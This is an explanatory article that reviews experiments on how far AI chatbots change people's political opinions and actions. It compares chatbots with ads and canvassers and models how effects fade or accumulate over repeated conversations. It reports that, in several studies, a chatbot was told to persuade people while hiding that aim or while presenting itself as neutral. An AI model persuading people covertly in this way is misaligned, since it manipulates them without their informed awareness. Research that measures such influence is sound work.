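Take a hypothetical study with an average effect of 3 points, in which 96% of the control group and 92% of the persuaded group finish. The share to remove is 4 ÷ 96, or 4.2% of the control group's finishers. Nobody knows which ones to remove, so the analyst calculates the effect twice, first without the highest-rated 4.2% and then without the lowest-rated 4.2%. If the ratings are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 25, each choice moves the control average by about 2.3 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.3 points, before allowing for ordinary sampling error. (The method assumes that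 talking with the persuader, compared with the control chat, only ever makes people more likely to leave, or only ever less likely.)

First ratings also help here. People's changes vary much less than their final ratings, so removing the most extreme changes moves the estimate less. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the bounds narrow to about 2.1 and 3.9. A difference of 4 percentage points in drop-out can leave a 3-point effect in doubt when researchers have only final ratings, but it creates much less doubt when they also have first ratings.

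### Signing a real petition

The outcomes discussed so far are opinion ratings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. Its two experiments randomly assigned each of 14,779 UK adults, recruited through Prolific, to one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. Most participants talked with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth had a neutral chat instead. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

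Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. To count as signing, people who agreed had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. The table shows the differences between the persuaded and control groups.

| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 participants) | Second experiment (9,950 participants) |
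|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 percentage points of people | 19.7 percentage points of people |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation rather than an alternative | 11.3 percentage points of people | 6.1 percentage points of people |
| Donated from their own study bonus | 8p more | Not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious fundraising task (maximum 100) | 2.3 more | Not measured |
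| Support for the petition (standardised effect) | 0.20 with instructions to give information about the issue; 0.07 with randomly chosen instructions | 0.15 |

Drop-out can't explain the increase in signing. In the first experiment, 4.0% of people left after the researchers assigned them to a group. Even if each group lost that share, and everyone missing from the control group would have signed but no one missing from the persuaded group would have, the increase would still be about 8 percentage points.

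The second experiment shows that a small attitude effect can be a misleading guide to what people do. The standardised effect on attitudes was 0.15, below Cohen's threshold of 0.2 for a "small" effect. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be less than 4 points, but the same conversations produced about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people.

The researchers found no sign that the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most also gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

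These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only 15 data points in one and 8 in the other, their 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The effect on signing also varied little between strategies, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so sampling error could easily hide a relationship. Because the correlations compare versions of the chatbot, they also don't show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

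The results for the fact-heavy strategy are more convincing. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue produced nearly three times the attitude effect of randomly chosen instructions, but about the same increase in signing (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at gaining signatures. This matters because supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy in the UK policy experiments. A developer or regulator who used only attitude ratings to find the most dangerous chatbot could pick the wrong one.

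### How opinions and actions come apart

This may be because the two effects occurred mostly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Supporters had little reason to change their opinion, but many hadn't yet acted on it.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 rate a petition at 85 and 40 rate it at 20. One chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets 12 more of the supporters to sign, so the average effect on attitudes is zero and signing rises by 12 percentage points. Another chatbot moves all 40 opponents from 20 to 40. The average attitude rises by 8 scale points, but none of them sign, because a rating of 40 still means they dislike the petition. Someone who saw only the attitude results would worry about the second chatbot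 and miss the first one's effect on signing.

The size of a shift in opinion, whether 3 points or 14, isn't enough to establish whether people will act differently. Researchers have to measure the action itself, preferably the specific action that matters. In the first petition experiment, the chatbots gained many signatures but raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus. Chatbots whose goal was to raise money increased donations much more.

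### Giving away a bonus

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, published in June 2026, included an experiment on donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

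Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6).

Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9p. Since nobody could give more than £1, six extra donors per hundred people can account for at most 6p of the AI's 14.7p lead per person. Most of the lead therefore came from donors giving larger amounts, which a study that recorded only whether people donated would have missed.

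This was also a text conversation with strangers, which isn't how canvassers usually work. The result shows that the AI was better at raising small sums by text, but not that it would do better than canvassers door to door.

### How much a cheap action shows

Signing a petition takes a couple of minutes, and participants had only just received the £1. It is reasonable to doubt that either result is strong evidence about voting, volunteering or giving away large sums. Both papers acknowledge that the stakes were low.

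The first petition experiment offers some support for this doubt. The most laborious action was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, and the number of clicks rose by only 2.3. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. People with bonuses of £2 or £4 gave 12p more than the control group, a small share of what they had.

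Measuring behaviour doesn't eliminate demand effects either. A participant may sign because a chatbot in a paid study has spent seven minutes asking them to, although giving a name and email address is a bigger favour than moving a slider. The control group heard no appeal, so the experiments can't show how many of the extra signatures a one-line request would have gained.

Actions that take little time or money still matter in politics. Campaigns and charities work hard to get signatures, email addresses and small donations, and a chatbot that produces them has a real effect even if it never changes a vote. Someone who is already going to vote can also choose a different candidate without spending extra time or money, although party loyalty may make switching hard. The objection about effort and expense therefore applies more strongly to turnout, volunteering and large donations than to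 the choice between candidates.

For vote choice, timing is the bigger problem. Participants could sign or donate moments after the conversation, before anyone had argued the other side. A voter may have weeks to forget the conversation or hear a counterargument. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months later.

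## Comparing a chatbot with political advertising and canvassing

Election campaigns, like chatbots, try to persuade voters who forget, hear from the other side and have loyalties that are hard to shift. Political scientists have measured the effects of letters, advertisements and doorstep visits, and readers of chatbot studies usually compare chatbots with those results. The results vary so much that the same 3-point shift can look enormous or ordinary, depending on which one it is compared with.

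### What campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical one, a campaign randomly chooses which voters will get a letter, phone call or visit, and researchers later ask both groups how they plan to vote. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, although few experiments had tested either.

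The researchers found some exceptions. Contact seemed to work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters. It also worked when campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect straight away, but that effect faded before the vote. Campaigns had more success in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide.

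Survey experiments on advertisements find small positive effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 real advertisements on about 34,000 people, using a control group that watched an unrelated commercial. On average, the ads moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect on vote choice was roughly 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

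One field test of digital advertising was far larger than either. In 2020, a group opposed to Donald Trump spent $8.9 million on an eight-month social media campaign aimed at persuadable voters in five swing states. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout, but it appeared to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so the experiment couldn't measure whether anybody switched sides.

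The most encouraging results for persuaders come from long conversations. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in South Florida for conversations of about ten minutes. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with what transgender people experience. Voters in the control group talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the reduction was still present three months later. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), also by Kalla and Broockman, tested the approach on a larger scale and included immigration. It found effects that lasted at least four months. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would be 2 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation were 25.

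| Evidence | How people encountered the message | Subject | When researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman (2018) | Mostly letters, calls and visits in ordinary life | Candidates in general elections | Mostly later, near the election | About zero |
| Coppock and colleagues (2020) | Short videos inside a survey | Presidential candidates | Immediately | About 1.2 scale points; 0.7 percentage points of people on vote choice |
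| Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) | Eight months of social media ads | Presidential candidates | After the election | No detectable effect on average turnout |
| Kalla and Broockman (2020) | Doorstep conversations | Prejudice and related policies | Up to four months later | 0.08 standard deviations |

### Why the yardsticks differ

Differences in attention probably explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Coppock and colleagues used forced exposure, meaning that participants are paid or required to attend to the message. The chatbot experiments do the same. Outside an experiment, a campaign letter may be thrown away unread, and a phone ad may be seen for half a second. Comparing a chatbot in a paid survey with a letter in ordinary life therefore mixes up how persuasive the message is with whether anyone notices it.

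Field researchers can correct for part of this when they know whom they reached. Suppose a campaign assigns 1,000 people to get a visit, canvassers find 300 of them at home, and support in the whole assigned group ends up 0.6 percentage points above the control group. If the other 700 were unaffected, the effect on the people who had the conversation is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2 percentage points. In the doorstep experiments on prejudice, canvassers also called on the control group, so the researchers could compare people who came to the door in both groups. This is the fairest campaign benchmark for a chatbot conversation in terms of attention.

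The topic matters at least as much, and probably did in the chatbot experiments too. Opinions about a ballot measure are easier to change than presidential preferences, because a party label reminds voters which candidate they prefer.

Timing also favours the chatbots. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment in late August and early September 2024, about two months before the election, and measured the main effect immediately after the conversation. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigning also works when contact comes early and its effect is measured immediately. Comparing an immediate chatbot effect with their overall estimate of zero therefore overstates the chatbot's advantage.

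The choice of comparison literature is open to dispute. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the candidate study, at first thought research on election advertising was irrelevant and recommended comparing the chatbots with other persuasive conversations. The researchers replied that the conversation studies they knew of concerned prejudice and policy, whereas the advertising studies concerned presidential elections, like their own, and the referees accepted this. Neither literature fully matches the American experiment, since advertising studies share only its subject and canvassing studies only its format.

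### "Four times as persuasive as an ad"

The best-known comparison comes from the American presidential experiment. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) repeated the comparison in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* and described the ad figure as an average. This ratio implies that the ads moved people by about 1 point, close to what Coppock and colleagues found.

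So the denominator is reasonable, but the numerator is the largest of several numbers that the researchers could have used. It includes only people who opposed the chatbot's candidate and talked with one of the two chatbots about policy, which worked better than talking about personality. The other chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points toward Trump. The ad average covers everybody, including people who already supported the candidate and had little room to move.

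The 3.9 points must also be a before–after change, because the American experiment had no neutral control group. The researchers told the referees that a large fraction of participants started at exactly 0 or 100 (*Peer Review File*). Some of the movement may therefore be regression to the mean. Coppock and colleagues instead measured their effect against a control group.

The table shows how the ratio changes with the numerator. The last row uses half of the 2.9-point gap between the two groups, on the assumption that the chatbots were equally persuasive.

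| Chatbot figure | Scale points | Ratio if ads move people 1 point | Ratio if ads move people 1.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely Trump voters, pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Likely Harris voters, pro-Trump chatbot | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average of those two | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| All participants, per chatbot | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The last row is the closest to what the ad experiments measured, and by that measure the chatbot is somewhat more effective than an ad, not four times as effective. On vote choice, the same halving gives shifts of 1.5 percentage points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump, about twice the 0.7 points for ads. That ratio is unreliable because the ad effect on vote choice could plausibly be zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can produce a multiple of any size.

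Even with the arithmetic fixed, the experiments differ in several ways, including their outcome scales. Participants in the ad experiments rated how much they liked a candidate, while those in the chatbot experiment had to place themselves between two candidates. Vargiu and Nai asked whether forcing that contrast might inflate the effect. The chatbot researchers replied that answers to the categorical vote question, which allowed for other candidates and for not voting, had shifted by a similar amount, which is fairly reassuring.

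The conversations also lasted about six minutes, whereas a campaign ad usually takes 30 or 60 seconds. If a 30-second ad moves people by 1 point, its effect is 2 points per minute of attention, while even the 3.9-point figure for the conversations is equivalent to 0.65 points per minute. Persuasion almost certainly doesn't build up at a steady rate, so the sixth minute may add much less than the first. Still, a campaign that could hold someone's attention for six minutes could use that time in other ways, such as showing a longer film.

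People also recognise ads, but it is less clear whether the chatbot participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The press release from Nature Asia says they did. But the methods text in the Peer Review File says the researchers described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and told participants that the purpose of the conversation was to see how humans and AI interact. Many participants no doubt realised after a message or two that the AI was trying to persuade them. Still, a persuader introduced as neutral may have an advantage over an ad that ends with a candidate approving the message.

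### What the referees asked

The Peer Review File shows how the wording of the comparison became more careful. One referee doubted that 2 or 3 points would matter in a crowded national election and asked the researchers to reconsider the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The referee argued that the effects would converge with those of earlier human-made messages after a correction for multiple comparisons. This is a mistake, as the researchers had already pointed out, because such corrections change how confident we should be that an effect exists but do not change its estimated size. The researchers added the corrections anyway, and the main conclusions held.

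The referee's broader point was sound, though. When they revised the paper, the researchers wrote that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential election. They added that people who join survey panels and agree to talk with an AI may be easier to persuade than people who don't. In the published abstract, Lin and colleagues still describe the effects as larger than those typically seen from video advertisements. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. These statements are compatible if the chatbot is, say, one and a half times as persuasive as an ad, but they are hard to reconcile with it being four times as persuasive for the average voter.

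### Chatbots and campaign videos in the same experiment

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by randomly assigning people from the same pool to a chatbot or an ad. Chen and colleagues did this in their two 2025 experiments, which involved 10,417 people according to the abstract. In the first, on in-state college tuition, some participants watched a three-minute video instead of talking with the chatbot. In the video, a teacher described talented students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had worked well in an earlier study.

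The video moved opinions by 0.349 on the five-point index, almost as much as the chatbot's 0.363. On a 0–100 scale, the difference is about a third of a point, with a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for the chatbot on this issue. Telling people they were talking with a human made no difference.

A three-minute film is longer than most political ads, so the second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Averaged across its three policies, the ads moved people slightly *more* than the chatbot did, by 0.059 on the five-point scale, or 1.5 points out of 100. When the researchers counted supporters instead, the two were practically identical. The difference was 0.1 percentage points of people, with a margin of error of about 2 points. (The paper prints this as "0.001 percentage points", but the standard error shows that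 the figure is a proportion.)

These results also show how misleading a comparison across studies can be. On the stretched scale, the chatbot in the second experiment moved opinions by a simple average of about 9 points across the three policies. Someone who divided that by the 1.25 points that Coppock and colleagues found for presidential ads would announce that chatbots are seven times as persuasive as advertising. Yet the ads that Chen and colleagues actually tested moved people by around 11 points. Ads about policies did eight or nine times as well as ads about presidential candidates had in 2016, and no AI was involved in either. (The two studies also differ in their outcome questions and participants.)

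The result may already be out of date. In a 2026 follow-up with newer models, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots did outperform campaign advertisements, by an amount that varied by model.

### A conversation or a single message

It is natural to assume that a chatbot's strength lies in answering back. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, put this to the test with GPT-4 in May 2024. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on how schools should handle divisive social and political topics. In every condition except the controls, the AI argued against the participant's own position. It did so in one of four ways:

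- one generic message
- one message tailored to the participant's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the AI asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the effects to grow in that order. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The persuasive conditions mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between those conditions.

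That seems to contradict the 2025 UK study, in which a conversation with GPT-4o added 2.9 points to the effect of a 200-word message. A difference of that size should have shown up in the American data. One likely reason it didn't is that the American conversations added no information. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument each participant received, and the summaries were much the same across formats. In the motivational interviews, the AI introduced no new information. A conversation may help mainly because it lets the persuader say more. If so, one that repeats a short message would add little.

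The researchers are cautious about generalizing from these results because their conversations lasted a few minutes at most and they tested only one kind of tailoring. Longer or repeated conversations could work differently.

### Chatbots and professional persuaders

The AI was much more persuasive than canvassers in the 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues. The contest included 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who held 975 conversations in total. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, gave them the policy issues a week in advance and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

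| Human persuaders | Effect relative to control (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers did about as well as the best amateurs from the tournament, which makes it doubtful that the experiment measured what canvassers are good at. As in the donation experiment, they had to type, and this time they argued about policy instead of raising money. The 5.9-point lead is therefore good evidence only about text chat, though campaigns do use it.

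The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters in the table comes from a model that pools the AI's results across experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points. Both estimates are defensible, but they differ enough that it is worth checking which one a summary uses.

Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only a point, which could be chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

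What did close the gap was slowing the AI down to human speed, which left it exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Why the results disagree

In Chen and colleagues' experiments the chatbot only tied with a video, while in the 2026 contest AI beat champion debaters. The best single explanation for the difference is the amount of information the AI provided. Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote a median of 258 words over the whole conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 contest wrote more than that in a single reply, and more than 1,700 words in a typical six-turn conversation.

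The slowed-down AI wrote about 350 words per conversation (55 words a message over 6.4 turns), not much more than the chatbots in the American experiments. Its effect was about 9.7 points, close to the 9 points in the first of those experiments and within the range of 5 to 12 in the second. The comparison is rough because the countries, issues and scales differed, but it suggests that the two teams' chatbots would have had more similar effects if they had written similar amounts.

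Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounts for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation across only 13 groups, and those that made more claims may also have been better in other ways. The slowdown experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the slowdown at random, although it changed the speed and length of the messages as well as the number of claims. Accuracy seems to matter less than it should, because the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

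The chatbots' instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on the training that doorstep canvassers get, and told the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues told their chatbot to supply information. On the doorstep, Kalla and Broockman found that exchanging personal stories was essential and that talking points alone had no lasting effect on prejudice. In the 2026 text chats, humans who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Perhaps empathy works less well in text, or works better on prejudice than on policy views. No experiment has yet varied the medium and the strategy together, which would be necessary to find out.

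Newer models probably explain some of the difference too, as the follow-up by Chen, Kalla and Le suggests. What the chatbot is compared with probably also matters. A professionally made ad packs a campaign's best material into 30 seconds, and it may be harder to outperform than a person who has to type every word.

Finally, the studies differed in how closely their outcome questions matched the arguments. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked about the exact policy the chatbot had argued for. Argyle and colleagues asked broader questions, such as whether the country should admit more immigrants, and broader attitudes are usually harder to move. This may partly explain why their effects were only 2.5 to 4 points, even though everyone in their experiments started out opposed.

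### "No better than humans" is not "no effect"

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*. With 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons, the average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a 0–100 scale with a hypothetical standard deviation of 25, it would be half a point. A hurried reader could take this as proof that AI persuasion doesn't work, but the figure is a difference between two effects:

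*AI–human difference = (AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human*

Subtracting one persuader's effect from another's cancels out the control group, so the difference doesn't show whether either persuader changed anyone's mind. It would be zero whether both moved people by 0 points or by 20. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the video differed by a third of a point, but each moved opinions by about 9 points. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters tied at nearly 10 points.

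An average near zero can also come from studies with opposite results. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the AI may have been clearly better in some settings and clearly worse in others. With only 12 comparisons, the researchers couldn't tell which features of the studies caused the differences. The humans used for comparison vary too. In the 2026 contest alone, the AI's lead ranged from 4 to 8 points depending on which humans it faced.

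### A checklist for a fair comparison

Readers can use this list to check a claim that a chatbot is several times as persuasive as an ad or a canvasser. Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments meet more of its conditions than the "four times" comparison does.

- Did researchers randomly assign the same pool of people to the chatbot, the rival method and a neutral control group? If the numbers come from separate studies, expect the subject and the participants to explain much of the gap.
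- Do both numbers cover the same kind of people? An effect on opponents belongs next to another effect on opponents.
- Are both effects relative to a control group, or is one a before–after change? If two chatbots argued opposite sides, does the figure describe one of them or the gap between them?
- Did both persuaders argue for the same position, and did everyone answer the same question at the same delay?
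- How did people come to see the message? Forced exposure on one side and ordinary life on the other is not a test of persuasiveness. The cost per persuaded voter also depends on this, since attention is expensive.
- How long did each one take, and how much did it say? Giving some participants the chatbot's arguments as a plain written message shows whether the conversation itself adds anything.
- Was the rival a good one, working in its usual medium? An ad that a campaign chose to run is a better test than one written for the study, and canvassers should get at least one round face to face.
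- Does the report give both effects and the difference between them, each with a margin of error? A ratio is worth quoting only if the smaller effect is clearly above zero.

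## Repeated conversations and fading effects

The comparisons so far concern a single conversation. But hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so someone could hear the same case from one many times. Whether a 3-point shift grows depends on how much of it remains when the next conversation starts and how much that conversation adds.

### The argument that small effects add up

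The classic defence of small effects comes from baseball. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked how much of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit is due to skill. Suppose the average player gets a hit 27% of the time, and the standard deviation between players is 2.5 percentage points. Then

*share of variation due to skill = variance in skill ÷ total variance = 0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003*

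Skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat. But a regular player bats hundreds of times a season, and over that many attempts the better hitters get clearly more hits.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer made a general version of this argument in 2019, suggesting that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but could have real consequences before long if the event keeps happening. A typical "small" chatbot effect is about this size. For example, a 3-point shift on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 is a standardised effect of 0.12, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 when the two groups are the same size.

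Farid Anvari and colleagues objected that researchers need evidence to claim that small effects accumulate. Repetition can amplify an effect, but people also get used to things, forget them or encounter opposing influences. Researchers who say that a small effect matters should therefore explain which of these processes they expect to have the largest effect, in enough detail for others to check.

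In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that even subtle effects can lead to large accumulated changes, given how many people rely on chatbots, but their experiment didn't test repeated persuasion on the same question. Chu (2025), in *The persuasiveness of political targeting*, makes a similar argument about election advertisements.

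The baseball example also differs from persuasion because changes in opinion can fade. A hit in April still counts toward the season's total in September, but an opinion that moved 3 points in April may have moved back by then, leaving no earlier gain for later conversations to add to.

### How much of the effect remains

Retention is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later date:

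*retention = later average effect ÷ immediate average effect*

Both effects should be relative to a control group. The table gives the follow-up results. A retention of 40% means that a 10-point effect has shrunk to 4 points.

| Study and outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, moral judgements (toward leniency) | 2 weeks | 5.9 scale points | 5.9 scale points | About 100% |
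| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | — | — | 36% and 42% in two sets of conversations |
| Chen and colleagues, average of three questions on immigrants and college costs | 5 weeks | 9.1 scale points | 5.2 scale points | 57% |
| Same, supporters of in-state tuition | 5 weeks | 15.5 percentage points of people | 6.9 | 45% |
| Same, supporters of government help with college costs | 5 weeks | 9.7 percentage points of people | 3.6 | 37% |
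| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 scale points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Same, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 scale points | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| Same, AI appeal for donations | 4.5 months | 21p of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect | — |

After about a month, around 40% to 60% of the shift in opinion is left, and most of what remains disappears within a year. All the rows on opinions concern policies or moral judgements. Preferences between well-known candidates may fade differently, and the effects of early campaign contact in general elections have tended to wear off before the vote.

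The choice of unit affects retention just as it affects the immediate effect. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average rating fell from 0.363 to 0.206 on the five-point scale, which is the 57% in the table. The gain in supporters shrank faster on all three questions. One likely reason is that someone who slips from "agree" back to "neutral" stops counting as a supporter, even if most of their movement has lasted. (The paper's text puts the tuition result at about 13 percentage points falling to about 5, or 38%. As with the immediate effect, the appendix figures are probably the correct ones.)

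These percentages are all imprecise. If we treat the sampling errors in the two measurements as independent, the 57% could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

Chatbot effects don't seem to fade unusually slowly, either. The three-minute video that Chen and colleagues also tested kept 56% of its effect, which fell from 0.349 to 0.196. In the 2026 study, the AI kept a larger share of its effect than the human persuaders did, but its lead over them still shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions changed without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading.

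The exception in the table is the study of moral judgements, which reports that the effect grew over two weeks. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and then a chatbot tried to change their ratings of some of them. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight afterwards and 6.81 two weeks later. But ratings of the acts in the control conversations had also fallen, by 0.03 straight afterwards and 0.20 two weeks later. Subtracting those declines leaves an effect of 0.47 both times, so it neither grew nor faded.

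Even that result is uncertain, because only 47 people returned, mostly young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot also argued for leniency only about acts that a participant had rated above the midpoint, so regression to the mean would have lowered some ratings anyway. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but I would still give the result much less weight than the larger studies.

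### Who came back, and what fading includes

Follow-ups lose far more people than the original experiments do. In the five-week study, 3,412 of 5,198 participants (66%) returned. The return rate was 68% in the control group and 65% among people who had talked with the chatbot, which isn't an alarming difference. A bigger problem is that the retention figure compares the immediate effect among all participants with the later effect among only those who returned. If the immediate effect among those who returned was 0.40, rather than the 0.363 measured among all participants, retention would be 52% instead of 57%. Both UK studies avoid this problem by calculating the immediate and later effects from the same people.

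Of the 4,055 people in the three policy experiments, 2,782 rated their opinions again in the UK follow-up of September 2026. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human, and the AI's advantage remained after the researchers corrected for drop-out. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up. However, they reused the original statistical models with the new ratings, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis. The result also combines two delays, about five months for participants in the canvasser experiment and about ten months for the others.

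Effects also fade for reasons other than forgetting, since participants talk to friends and read the news before the follow-up. The American follow-up ran from 22 to 27 January 2025, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, when immigration was heavily covered. Retention therefore already reflects whatever opposing messages people normally come across.

Some of the measured effect that fades may not have been persuasion. Suppose 2 points of a 10-point effect are politeness toward the researchers, and a month later the politeness is gone and 4 points remain. Measured retention is 40%, but half of the real 8-point change has survived. Politeness wouldn't build up across conversations, so projections for repeated conversations should start from 8 points instead of 10.

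### A simple model of repetition

Suppose that every conversation adds *d* points, and that a share *r* of whatever effect a person has built up survives until the next conversation. Then

*effect just after conversation n = d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)*

As the conversations continue, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the effect approaches a limit:

*highest effect = d ÷ (1 − r)*

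Suppose a chatbot moves people by 3 points per conversation, and 40% of the effect remains after each month. If people talk to it once a month, 1.2 points are left from the first conversation when the second begins. The second brings the total to 4.2 points, and the third to about 4.7. The effect right after each conversation levels off at 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points, and falls to 2 before the next one.

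If the conversations are weekly, less of the effect fades between them. There are about 4.33 weeks in a month, so weekly retention is 0.4 to the power of 1 ÷ 4.33, or 0.81. The effect reaches 9 points after four conversations and about 14 after ten, and eventually levels off at nearly 16.

These numbers help explain why people disagree so much about the same 3-point result. Someone who assumes one conversation a month will expect an effect of 5 points, while someone who assumes one a week will expect three times as much.

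The calculation makes four strong assumptions: each conversation adds as much as the first, the effect fades at a constant rate, there is no rival campaign, and people keep taking part. The first assumption is clearly wrong for frequent conversations, because daily ones would produce an effect of 101 points on a 100-point scale.

### When each conversation adds less

Later conversations will probably persuade less than earlier ones. Chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying information, and one that has already presented its best information will have less to add. People whose views have already shifted a lot also have less room to shift further.

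One way to include this in the model is to set a ceiling, *M*, on how far the conversations can ever move someone. Each conversation then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If the first moves people 3 points toward a ceiling of 10, it closes 30% of the gap, and so does every later one. The formula becomes

*highest effect = d ÷ (1 − r + r × d ÷ M)*

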